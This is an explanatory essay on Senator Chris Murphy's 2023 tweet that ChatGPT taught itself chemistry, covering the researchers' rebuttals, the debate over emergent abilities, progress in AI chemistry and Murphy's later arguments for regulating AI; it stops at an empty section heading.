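# Senator Chris Murphy's 2023 warning about ChatGPT and his later case for regulating AI

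## The March 2023 tweet and where its claim came from

Chris Murphy, a Democrat, has represented Connecticut in the United States Senate since 2013. In March 2023 he warned on Twitter that ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released four months earlier, had taught itself advanced chemistry. AI researchers replied within hours that he had misdescribed the technology, and within days the tweet had become a news story about how poorly lawmakers understood AI. Murphy has argued for regulating AI ever since.

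Murphy trained as a lawyer and spent six years in the House of Representatives before joining the Senate. By early 2023 he was known for foreign policy, gun control and bipartisan negotiation, but had no comparable reputation on technology.

Murphy posted the tweet on the night of Sunday 26 March, Washington time. The copy embedded in an article by Gizmodo (2023) is dated 27 March, most likely because of time zones, and Vice, in *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*, also dated it to Monday. The six-sentence tweet began, "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." Murphy wrote that the skill "wasn't built into the model" and that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn it. He claimed that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" and then "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". He ended with a warning: "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

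The chemistry claim in Murphy's tweet was older than GPT-4, but the timing could easily have led readers to assume he was reacting to that model. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model ChatGPT first ran on, on 14 March. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that, in the week after the tweet, hundreds of people from industry, policy and academia signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on developing anything "more powerful than GPT-4".

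### How a chatbot comes to answer chemistry questions

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This text, called the training data, is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training software then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does follow. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

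GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's first model descends, has 175 billion parameters. Its training took months and hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web, according to the chemists Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit (2022), in *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?*

A language model can pick up chemistry from patterns in its training data. Suppose the data contain many sentences such as "ethanol and acetic acid react to give ethyl acetate and water" and "methanol and butanoic acid react to give methyl butanoate and water." The model can lower its penalty a little by storing each sentence. It can lower it much further if its parameters capture the shared pattern, that an alcohol and a carboxylic acid yield an ester whose name begins with a part from the alcohol and ends with a part from the acid. When someone later asks what butanol and propanoic acid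 give, the most likely continuation is butyl propanoate and water, even if no such sentence appeared in the training data and nobody wrote a rule about esters. The same process also produces mistakes, because the penalty measures agreement with the text, not truth. Where the training data contain little on a topic, the model can produce a plausible wrong answer as readily as a right one.

A model at this stage only continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions. So the company fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. For a chatbot, these are typically example answers that people have written, followed by people's ratings of the model's own answers. This training makes the kinds of replies people like more likely.

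OpenAI then put a chat window on its model and opened it to the public in November 2022. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's questions about chemistry or anything else "because OpenAI put that kind of interface on it".

### The A.I. Dilemma

Murphy cited no source in the tweet. *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*, an article in the Daily Beast, quoted an unnamed person close to the matter who traced the tweet to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns about the social effects of technology. Both were already well known from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The Washington Post reported in April 2023 that Murphy had tweeted after watching the same presentation, "The A.I. Dilemma".

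The talk grew out of calls that both of them received in January 2023 from people inside the AI labs, as Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). They turned what they heard into slides and, according to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023), showed them to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center's page on the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, dates it to 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4 came out.

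How Murphy came across the talk is less clear. The Center for Humane Technology released the audio as a podcast on 24 March, two days before he tweeted, but a list of media it recommends has the video under 5 April. He could have heard the podcast. If he watched the talk, he probably saw a live showing or a recording that was not yet public. Which version he saw or heard matters a little, because Harris and Raskin were constantly adding new material and the wording may have varied between showings. Raskin told the audience that they missed important developments unless he checked Twitter a couple of times a day.

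Harris and Raskin spent less than a minute of their talk on chemistry. They mainly argued that social media had been humanity's "first contact" with AI, that it had gone badly, and that a handful of companies were now racing to push language models into daily life before anyone knew whether they were safe. Part of their case rested on emergent abilities, which are skills that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, without specific training. Raskin's examples were arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and guessing what another person is thinking. Harris added that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that he believed people had discovered this only the week before. He said anyone who tried ChatGPT would find it better at research chemistry than many AIs "specifically trained for doing research chemistry". He then gave a weapons example, and Raskin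 added that people had discovered the knowledge only after the product had shipped.

The similar wording leaves little doubt about the link to Harris, whether or not the anonymous source is reliable. "Taught itself" is Harris's phrase. "It wasn't built into the model" is close to his earlier remark about capacities that "you didn't bake into the inanimate clay". The line about making knowledge available to anyone who asked also resembles Harris's earlier statement that "we" had just shipped the ability to over 100 million people, although Murphy described ChatGPT, rather than people, as providing it.

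Nothing in the talk corresponds to the tweet's word "decided", and both speakers warned against the idea that the models have intentions. The clay remark comes from a passage in which Harris compared the models to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. He told the audience there that he was "not saying that they're agentic", that is, that they have goals of their own and act on them. Raskin gave a similar caution a few minutes later. But these were two brief asides in a talk of about an hour, and other remarks strongly suggested to listeners that the models did have intentions. One was the phrase "silently taught themselves". Another was a joke Raskin made soon after the chemistry passage, that if you teach an AI to fish, it will "teach itself biology, chemistry, oceanography" and then fish every fish to extinction.

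### The closest match in the research

Harris named no study when he made the chemistry claim, and no document found so far identifies one. The closest match is a February 2023 preprint, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, by Kevin Jablonka of the Swiss university EPFL and colleagues. The date fits a talk given in early March, if "last week" was meant loosely. The result also fits, since the team reported that a general language model performed about as well as conventional machine-learning techniques for chemistry, and sometimes better, particularly when data were scarce.

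Harris and Raskin, who had contacts in the labs, could instead have heard about tests of an unreleased model. At least one chemist, Andrew White, had worked with early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023). But the preprint fits Harris's account better, because he spoke of a fresh discovery about ChatGPT, which was already public, and of a comparison with purpose-built chemistry AIs.

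Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit had described the method in their 2022 workshop paper. They started from tables of known properties of molecules and materials and rewrote each row as a question with its answer. In one example, the question is about the carbon dioxide coefficient of a particular porous crystal, roughly a measure of how readily the crystal takes up the gas, and the answer is "high". They used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-3 on these pairs, then tested it on substances they had held back and compared its answers with those of other machine-learning methods trained on the same data. All the computing cost about $1,000.

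One test concerned photoswitches, molecules that flip between two shapes under light. The task was to sort them into five equal groups by the wavelength of light they absorb. With only ten training examples, GPT-3 scored an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.71 to 0.79 for three rival methods. These accuracy scores appear to be averages over the five groups, on which blind guessing would score about 0.68. The difference is clearer in the micro-averaged F1 score, which for a task like this equals the share of molecules put in the right group. GPT-3 scored 0.64 on that measure, and the rivals scored between 0.28 and 0.44.

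GPT-3 lost its lead when more data were available. With 300 examples, it reached an accuracy of 0.87 or 0.88, while the best specialised method reached 0.91. In predicting the wavelength itself from 350 examples, GPT-3 was off by 21 to 23 nanometres on average and the best specialised method by 14.

Some of GPT-3's general training did carry over. It won the ten-example test only when the questions used ordinary chemical names, and did no better than its rivals when they used the compact codes that chemists use to write molecules as text. Jablonka and colleagues suggest that the names may carry more chemical context. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that, for the later journal version, the team also tested the model on metal alloys for which a Google search found no exact match. This makes it less likely that the model was only repeating answers from the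 web.

### From study to talk to tweet

If Harris did have this work in mind, his presentation left out the people who taught the model. Chemists had picked the data, written the questions and answers and paid for the extra training, so the model did not gain the ability silently. The preprint's abstract may partly explain the omission. According to the abstract, researchers could adapt language models to chemistry "by simply prompting them with chemical questions in natural language", and it does not mention fine-tuning. Anyone who read only the abstract would conclude that the model had the whole ability all along.

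The experiments also used a different model, GPT-3 fine-tuned for a single chemical task, while Harris spoke of what anybody would find by opening ChatGPT. Jablonka made this distinction in the ETH Board's *GPT-3 transforms chemical research*, saying that ChatGPT's answers to chemical questions typically went no further than Wikipedia, which was the reason for fine-tuning. *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science applications*, a follow-up study, starts from the same premise, that current models have "limited chemical knowledge" but can learn to predict chemical properties through fine-tuning.

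Harris's claim about ChatGPT had some basis but was far too broad. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (May 2023), a benchmark of GPT models on eight chemistry tasks, found them "selectively competitive". They did well at choosing between categories, ranking options and describing molecules in words. On one of the harder sets of reactions, they predicted yields as badly as the other methods did. "Research chemistry" covers much more than these tasks, including planning a synthesis and working out why it failed.

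Models have since moved a long way towards what Harris described. In a November lecture, Jablonka (2024) showed that leading models beat human chemists on average on a large set of questions, though results varied widely by topic. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model, working with an automated laboratory, had proposed an improvement to a known reaction, and that chemists found the proposal surprising and interesting. The ChatGPT available in March 2023 could not do either of these things.

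Harris had compared ChatGPT with other chemistry programs and said "I believe" before giving the date of the discovery. Murphy's tweet about "advanced chemistry" also left out that comparison and the hedge. Because he named neither the talk nor its speakers, his readers had no easy way to find the source of his claim. He also added the word "decided", which Vice picked out for its headline.

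## The researchers' rebuttals, Murphy's reply and who was right

Murphy's critics objected that he had described ChatGPT wrongly, and that alarm about machines with minds of their own distracts politicians from the harm automated systems already do. A person could accept one objection without the other, but news coverage tended to treat them as one.

### The objections

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote the best-known reply. She told Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "Every sentence is incorrect." In an email to the Daily Beast she explained that ChatGPT gets its training text from people, has no intentions and decides nothing. Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create a standard notation for software design, told Murphy that the claim was "simply not true". Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team,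 asked him not to spread misinformation. Emily Bender complained to Gizmodo that Murphy had treated a product as an independent being. She said that ChatGPT was an artefact designed by people at OpenAI and that its apparent skill at chemistry came from the text they had fed it.

Twitter users later attached a note to the tweet that, according to Vice, called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and said this was "not actual learning". That is not a good description either. A system that only averaged its training text could not name the product of a reaction missing from that text, and "learning" is the ordinary technical word for what happens in training.

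Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the political objection most forcefully. He had advised the Biden White House and helped develop its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told VentureBeat that Murphy was "perpetuating fear-mongering" about a hypothetical danger while real ones went unaddressed. As an example, he said tax authorities were auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers because of an automated decision system that was not sentient. He also mentioned claims that ChatGPT would be used on a suicide hotline, and said any software doing that job needed strict rules.

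Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was more worried about corporate power. She told Gizmodo that this sort of hype exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from how heavily the AI wave depends on a handful of firms. Bender suspected that the firms welcomed this distraction. She told the Daily Beast that OpenAI would rather have policymakers worry about "doomsday scenarios involving sentient machines" than regulate data collection and automated decisions.

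Venkatasubramanian thought Murphy was "genuinely concerned" but had fallen for an organised campaign of disinformation, though he could not say who ran it. He mentioned a "show-and-tell" in Washington and San Francisco, which sounds a lot like the showings of "The A.I. Dilemma". If he meant those, "organised" is fair, because a campaign group was briefing influential people. But disinformation means deliberate deception, and he offered no evidence of that. The critics may well be right that worrying about future AI leaves politicians with less attention for present harms, but none of them showed that it does.

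Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who wrote the book *More Than a Glitch*, took a milder view. She told Gizmodo that Murphy was a lawmaker "learning in public". Many people have misconceptions about AI, she said, and it is fine to be wrong while you learn.

### Murphy's reply

Murphy answered within hours in several tweets. "I get it", he wrote, adding that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He said that of course he knew AI does not learn or teach itself the way a human does, and that he had been using shorthand. He was not talking about "AI going rogue and destroying humanity". He was "pretty sure" of his premise that outsourcing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous and that "we aren't having a functional conversation about this". He also accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology"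 by ridiculing those who did not use the industry's terms.

The Daily Beast took the reply as a hint that he might have been mistaken. There is little sign of that in the wording.

The shorthand defence works for part of the tweet. "Taught itself" is roughly true if it means that the model picked up chemistry from general text without anyone teaching it chemistry in particular, but "decided to teach itself" is not shorthand for anything true. The premise Murphy defended, about handing human work to machines, also does not appear in the original tweet. It is more defensible than the tweet, and it covers Venkatasubramanian's own example, in which a government has partly handed the human job of choosing whom to audit to software.

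Murphy's charge of bullying does not fit the people who had answered him. Mitchell responded to it that week in an essay, *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. She wrote that she had long admired Murphy and regretted not wording her tweet more politely. His response made her feel "terrible, and somewhat angry". She had replied because an important politician was spreading false and frightening claims to more than a million followers. She found the accusation "strange and ironic", since many of his critics, herself included, strongly favoured the kind of transparency and accountability he was pushing for. Bender, West and Venkatasubramanian had all called for regulation in the same interviews where they criticised him.

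### The tweet, sentence by sentence

The tweet's opening sentence, that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", is misleading but has some basis. Researchers call next-token training self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own answers and nobody has to label it. That term is fairly close to Murphy's phrase, but "itself" leaves out the people who chose the text, wrote the training software and paid for the computing.

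Whether ChatGPT's chemistry was "advanced" is more debatable than Murphy's critics allowed. Vice reported that chemists replying to him called its grasp of the subject "superficial and often wrong". But in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years*, a review published in March 2026, the chemists Glen Hocky and Andrew White write that by the time ChatGPT came out, they already felt that language models had "a fairly advanced knowledge of chemistry baked in". They had tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, by turning chemistry questions into small programming tasks, such as writing a function that gives the pressure of an ideal gas. Codex got most of the problems mostly right if they worded the question carefully. That is good undergraduate work, but some way short of research. White also has a stake in the subject, since he owns shares in three companies that automate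 scientific discovery.

Whether Murphy was right that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" depends on what "built in" means. Mitchell argued that it was built in because the training data contained lots of text about chemistry. Hocky and White's phrase "baked in" suggests the same view. If Murphy meant that no engineer set out to give the model this particular skill, he was probably right, since Hocky and White say that developers train such models "without a specific task in mind". Outsiders could not check how much chemistry OpenAI had included, because the company had not disclosed its sources. Booch, though annoyed with Murphy, called that secrecy unethical.

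Murphy's statement that "nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is defensible. Nobody wrote rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and even Vice, in an article mocking the tweet, conceded that developers do not train these models for every task they can do. Vice attributed this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the user's prompt. That explains how a model can take on an unfamiliar kind of question, but ChatGPT's knowledge of chemistry came from its training data. In the essay, Mitchell objects to "teach itself", "decide" and "built into", but does not argue separately against the claim that nobody programmed it.

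The next sentence is wrong on both counts. ChatGPT did not decide to learn anything, and OpenAI, not ChatGPT, made the knowledge available. For a legislator this is the worst mistake in the tweet, because a law can bind a company but not a chatbot. Mitchell's essay quotes a statement by critics of language models, including Bender and Gebru, that makes the same point, saying accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Three years later, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, Mitchell wrote that if we think of AI as a tool, we might regulate it like medical devices or cars, but if we think of it as an agent that may go rogue, we will want something more aggressive, such as limits on computing power.

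The companies share some of the blame for the confusion. Venkatasubramanian called it deceptive that ChatGPT showed three dots, as if it were thinking, and displayed its words one at a time, as if someone were typing. The dots were a design choice, but the word-by-word display is less clear-cut because the model does produce its text one token at a time.

Murphy's remaining claims, "Something is coming" and "We aren't ready", are a forecast and a judgement. The Daily Beast agreed with both, adding that Murphy was himself an example of someone who wasn't ready. Venkatasubramanian complained that something was already here and that nobody had been ready for it, which doesn't really contradict Murphy.

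Mitchell's claim that "every sentence is incorrect" is therefore an overstatement, though she was right about the most important sentence. She may have meant only the four sentences about ChatGPT, but one of those is defensible, and whether another is correct depends on what "built" means.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

Murphy's "Something is coming" drew much of its force from the emergent abilities in Harris and Raskin's talk, which researchers were already arguing about. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had described them as abilities on which performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply, in a way that couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

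A month after Murphy's tweet, Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues argued that these jumps were a mirage. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) explains their argument that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, its expected score is *p* to the tenth power. If *p* rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though the models' accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

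Schaeffer's team looked at 29 scoring methods and found no emergence in 25 of them. The other four were harsh in this way. The team also produced the effect on purpose by applying harsh scoring to an image model, a type of system for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, ever emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

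Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) responded to this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by comparing models by loss, their average training penalty, instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) proposes a mechanism. Its experiments followed models through training on simple tasks such as copying a string of text. The ability appeared abruptly when the model learned an attention pattern, roughly a tendency to draw on particular earlier words, and the timing varied with the model's random starting values. Transplanting the learned pattern into an earlier version of the model could make the ability appear sooner. Larger models acquired the ability sooner and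 more often.

The mirage argument therefore explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, reaches the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

This argument doesn't settle whether Murphy's tweet was right, because it concerns whether abilities arrive suddenly, not whether someone put them there on purpose. Schaeffer's steadily improving model still learns arithmetic without anyone programming it to. His finding is also less reassuring in practice. All-or-nothing scoring is often what matters in chemistry, since a ten-step synthesis produces nothing if one step is impossible. Gradual progress gives a government some warning only if someone measures it and publishes the results.

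### What the models can now do in chemistry

Several of the critics went beyond the tweet and made claims about what systems like ChatGPT can and cannot be. Bender told Gizmodo that their makers design them to mimic human communication, "but not to actually understand the language much less reason". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Western New England University, told Murphy in a response quoted by The Stack (2024) that ChatGPT had not learned chemistry but had "learned how chemistry papers are written".

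Whether a program understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. But chemists can test O'Neill's version of the claim. If a system can only imitate how chemistry papers sound, its proposals should read well but fail in the laboratory.

In a 2026 review, Hocky and White graded their 2021 predictions about how language models would affect chemistry. A journal editor had turned down the topic because the benefits for chemists were "not sufficiently clear". They judged six predictions right, three partially right and two wrong. They had expected the models to speed up research and disrupt teaching, but had not foreseen agents, which are models that use tools and choose their own next steps, or reasoning models, which check their work before answering. One reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, correctly answered five midterm exam questions in under a minute from a poor photograph of the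 paper. Hocky and White still warn that models invent things, and they describe automated laboratory research as limited to a few examples.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes one of the newer examples, in which GPT-5.4 improved a reaction called Chan–Lam coupling. The reaction joins carbon to nitrogen, a bond found in many medicines, but it works badly with a useful family of molecules called primary sulfonamides. GPT-5.4 identified that weakness and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. An automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one then ran 10,080 reactions. The average yield, the share of the possible product actually obtained, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. When chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand, yields improved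 in 11 and more than doubled in eight of those.

People did much of this work. They wrote the prompts, chose four proposals from the few the system had ranked highest out of thousands, and ruled out a solvent they thought might react with some of the oxidants. Selection on that scale could make a mediocre source of ideas look good. Still, three of the four proposals held up in the laboratory, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only to sound like a chemist.

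A newer project was faster. Molecule.one reports on its page *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* that Google's Gemini 4 and its own Maria system conceived and validated a new reaction process in 31 days. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) gives more detail. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists checked and corrected the plan. Most of the experiments failed because two ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. After they replaced one ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts produced the desired compound. The models also made up facts when analysing scientific papers, so Bender's worry about plausible falsehoods still applies.

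### "Just predicting the next word"

The journalist Kelsey Piper criticized the mimicry claim in a 2026 article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She calls the idea that AI merely predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation", a borrowed term for claims that are rarely outright false but mislead educated readers. She was responding to an article in The Atlantic, but much of her argument also applies to the 2023 rebuttals.

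Piper first points to how chatbots are trained. She asked GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text, who was president in 1880, and it carried on with invented history. Today's chatbots answer the question because their makers have fine-tuned them. She then points to what the systems do. She asked Anthropic's Claude to find a suitable text-prediction model and install it on her laptop, and it did so in under five minutes. In another window, Claude was rewriting parts of a video game for her and fixing its own errors.

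One reader commented on the article that every language model, at every stage, is still a next-token predictor, and that later training only shifts the predictions. That describes the output correctly, but you can't infer much from it about what the system can do, because a correct proof or a working synthesis also comes out one token at a time. Piper also overreaches when she credits almost all of the models' intelligent behaviour to the later training. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as she admits, and Hocky and White recall that GPT-3 could do complex text tasks after seeing a few examples, without extra training for them.

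In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Mitchell concedes more than her 2023 replies might suggest. She writes that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models", and she credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with help on long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she disputes that the systems understand the world as people do. She argues that their abilities are jagged, meaning that they do superbly on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. In a test by Apple researchers, models did substantially worse on simple sums about picking kiwis when the question included the irrelevant detail that some of the fruit were small. That test dates from 2025 at the latest, and models have improved a great deal since.

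Mitchell and Piper agree that "autocomplete" is a poor account of current systems, but they disagree about what to expect from those systems. Piper says that for most computer tasks, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to imagine a very smart, very motivated human. Mitchell says that skill at one task reliably predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI.

Recent chemistry tests partly support both Murphy and the researchers. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models hard multi-step problems, mostly in organic chemistry. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, compared with 36.3% for human experts, but that model is about a year old. The models' unevenness is more interesting than the ranking. On simple questions, the reasoning models predicted a compound's properties with about 90% accuracy. Yet no model scored above 56.6% at turning a compound's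 common name into the text code for its structure, which ordinary chemistry software does almost perfectly.

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, tested much newer models. They gave nine of them 300 drawings of molecules and asked for the position of every atom in space. GPT-6 Astra got 76.0% right and the weakest model 25.0%. Some of the pattern looks quite human, since big molecules were harder than small ones and those containing metals were harder than the rest. Seven of the nine models correctly built malayamycin A, a natural product, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well overall, missed two bold bonds that show which way parts of the molecule point. It worked out the four shapes that were still possible and picked the one with the lowest energy. That calculation is sophisticated, but it cannot reveal which molecule the chemist had drawn.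 A human chemist with the same skills would probably have looked at the drawing again.

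## Murphy's argument since 2023 and its opponents

Murphy's 2023 tweet described a chatbot as making decisions, but by 2025 he was writing about the decisions of AI companies, which is much closer to what Emily Bender and his other critics had wanted. He now argues that a few firms are racing each other to build AGI, that AGI will take people's jobs and replace their friends, and that the firms invoke China to stop governments from writing rules.

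He made this case in an essay and two speeches, all from 2025. The essay appeared on Substack on 16 June, three months after a trip to Silicon Valley where, an aide told Axios, he met AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics. He spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 29 September. He must have given his speech at the Paris Institute of Political Studies after 11 February, because in it he responds to one that Vice President JD Vance gave at a Paris summit that day (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*).

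Murphy wants AI regulated, but he also expects it to bring benefits. According to his office's *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*, he said in Paris that AI would probably be "bigger than the printing press", and that it would speed up medical advances and make production cheaper. In the essay, he argued that government should regulate AI from the outset, as it did with railroads and the internet. That history is questionable, because Congress created no federal railroad regulator until 1887, more than half a century after the first lines opened, and largely did not regulate the early internet.

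### Jobs

"The job displacement will be massive and devastating", Murphy wrote in the essay, which his office quotes at length. "That's just common sense." He expects AI to create too few jobs to replace the lost ones, and companies to send many of the new jobs to countries with cheaper labour.

At Brookings, Murphy said AGI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), an AI-generated summary of his office's press release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had given Axios the same figure that spring. Shane Harris's *AI “Job Apocalypse” Could Be the Biggest Political Issue* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AI could also push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator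 from Missouri, cited the same range within five years and attributed it to "experts". Both parties seem to have relied on one executive's forecast. By March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei had stopped giving specific figures and wrote only of "unusually painful" disruption.

So far the labour market has not matched the forecast. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million people on payrolls.

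The count could be too high or too low. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. But a count of layoffs leaves out the junior jobs that companies never advertise, which matter most for a forecast about entry-level work. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry.

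Goldman's figures also cast some doubt on Murphy's claim about new jobs. The bank estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs in its count. These American construction jobs cannot move abroad, though they may not outlast the building boom. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, lists Goldman's Jan Hatzius, the consultancy McKinsey and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among those who expect AI to add jobs on balance, as earlier technologies did.

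The precedent is good evidence about AI that takes over particular tasks, but weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition could also do the new office jobs that economists expect to appear. This is the best case for Murphy's pessimism, and it depends on AGI arriving, being cheap enough to use everywhere, and employers wanting to use it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that consequences such as unemployment "have yet to materialize and may not". Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, and unemployment would have to more than double by then to reach the bottom of his predicted range.

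### Friendship, creativity and thought

Murphy's cultural argument is less familiar than his argument about jobs, but he seems to care about it at least as much. In Paris he warned of young people growing more isolated "as robot friends replace real friends". At the Munich Security Conference in 2026, according to his office's *Murphy In Munich On AI*, he said that societies could collapse "spiritually" if they handed "conversation, friendship, creativity, problem solving" to machines too quickly. The idea fits the wider thesis of his May 2026 book, *Crisis of the Common Good*, which Kirkus Reviews describes as an argument that individualism and profit-driven economics have frayed American society.

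If people get meaning from solving problems and looking after friends, a chatbot that does both very well is more of a threat than one that does them badly, because people will use it more. The 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT really knew chemistry is therefore irrelevant to this worry.

Some researchers see benefits in the same products. The sociologist Elyakim Kislev, whose book received an unfavourable review in The Nation, argues that AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, help people manage loneliness, anxiety and depression. He thinks the remaining obstacle is social acceptance. The effect of a companion depends largely on who uses it. It can keep an isolated person company, but it can also take up the hours a teenager would have spent with friends, and Murphy talks mostly about the second case.

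The conservative writer Frank Filocomo, in RealClearBooks' *Senator Chris Murphy Almost Gets It* (2026), agrees with Murphy that smartphones and now AI have pulled Americans away from one another, but calls his remedies "all wrong". He thinks the federal government can't rebuild communities the way churches, local businesses and voluntary associations do. He cites the conservative scholar Yuval Levin, who warned Murphy in person that the government should protect families, churches and clubs without trying to do their work for them. This is a fair objection to much of the book's programme, but a weaker one to rules for AI companions. Keeping a company's chatbot away from children doesn't replace anything a church or club would do, and Levin might well count it as protection.

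Murphy applied his argument to education at a 2026 hearing of the Senate's health and education committee. He said there was no way to "overhype the damage" AI had already done to children, who had "outsourced critical thinking", friendship and even moral advice. He proposed that experts approve AI tools before teachers get them, much as states license teachers. The experts would check that a tool supports teaching and isn't meant mainly to increase usage.

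The witness he questioned most, Erin Mote, was worried too, but her evidence was more mixed. In the transcript published by Murphy's office, she describes "cognitive surrender", a term from researchers at Wharton for handing over one's judgement along with the task. She also said that learning rose by about 4.5 percentage points when a human worked with a student without AI, and by 10 when an AI tool gave that person diagnostic information and hints. She named no study for those numbers. If they hold up, Murphy's "no way to overhype" is too sweeping, but they fit his proposal quite well because they suggest that the benefit depends on how a tool is designed and used. Mote didn't endorse licensing, preferring benchmarks and state-run trials that would show schools what works. When she suggested that adults were at much less risk than children, Murphy replied that it was "a little naive" to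 think adults were immune.

### The race to market

Murphy attributes all this to competition. He wrote that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were "in a race to deploy consumer-facing, job-killing AGI as quickly as possible", and that any talk of ethical AI was "just whitewash". His evidence is mostly what he heard and saw in meetings. He recalled Altman and other AI leaders embracing regulation when they toured Capitol Hill, then backing away from it once Donald Trump returned to office.

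The argument holds even if the executives are sincere. A company that pauses to make its product safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry. Only a rule that binds all of them removes that reason. Ferguson, who is no ally of Murphy's, similarly describes a "barely controlled" race among a handful of companies, limited only by money and physical resources.

"Whitewash" is harder to defend, because the companies haven't all behaved alike. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator who helped pass California's AI safety law, complained in late 2025 that the industry was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules, but he specifically exempted Anthropic from the criticism. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic in a post as "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on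 Fear-Mongering*). A firm whose ethics were only for show would have little reason to support binding rules unless it expected to profit from them, as Sacks thought Anthropic did.

### The race with China

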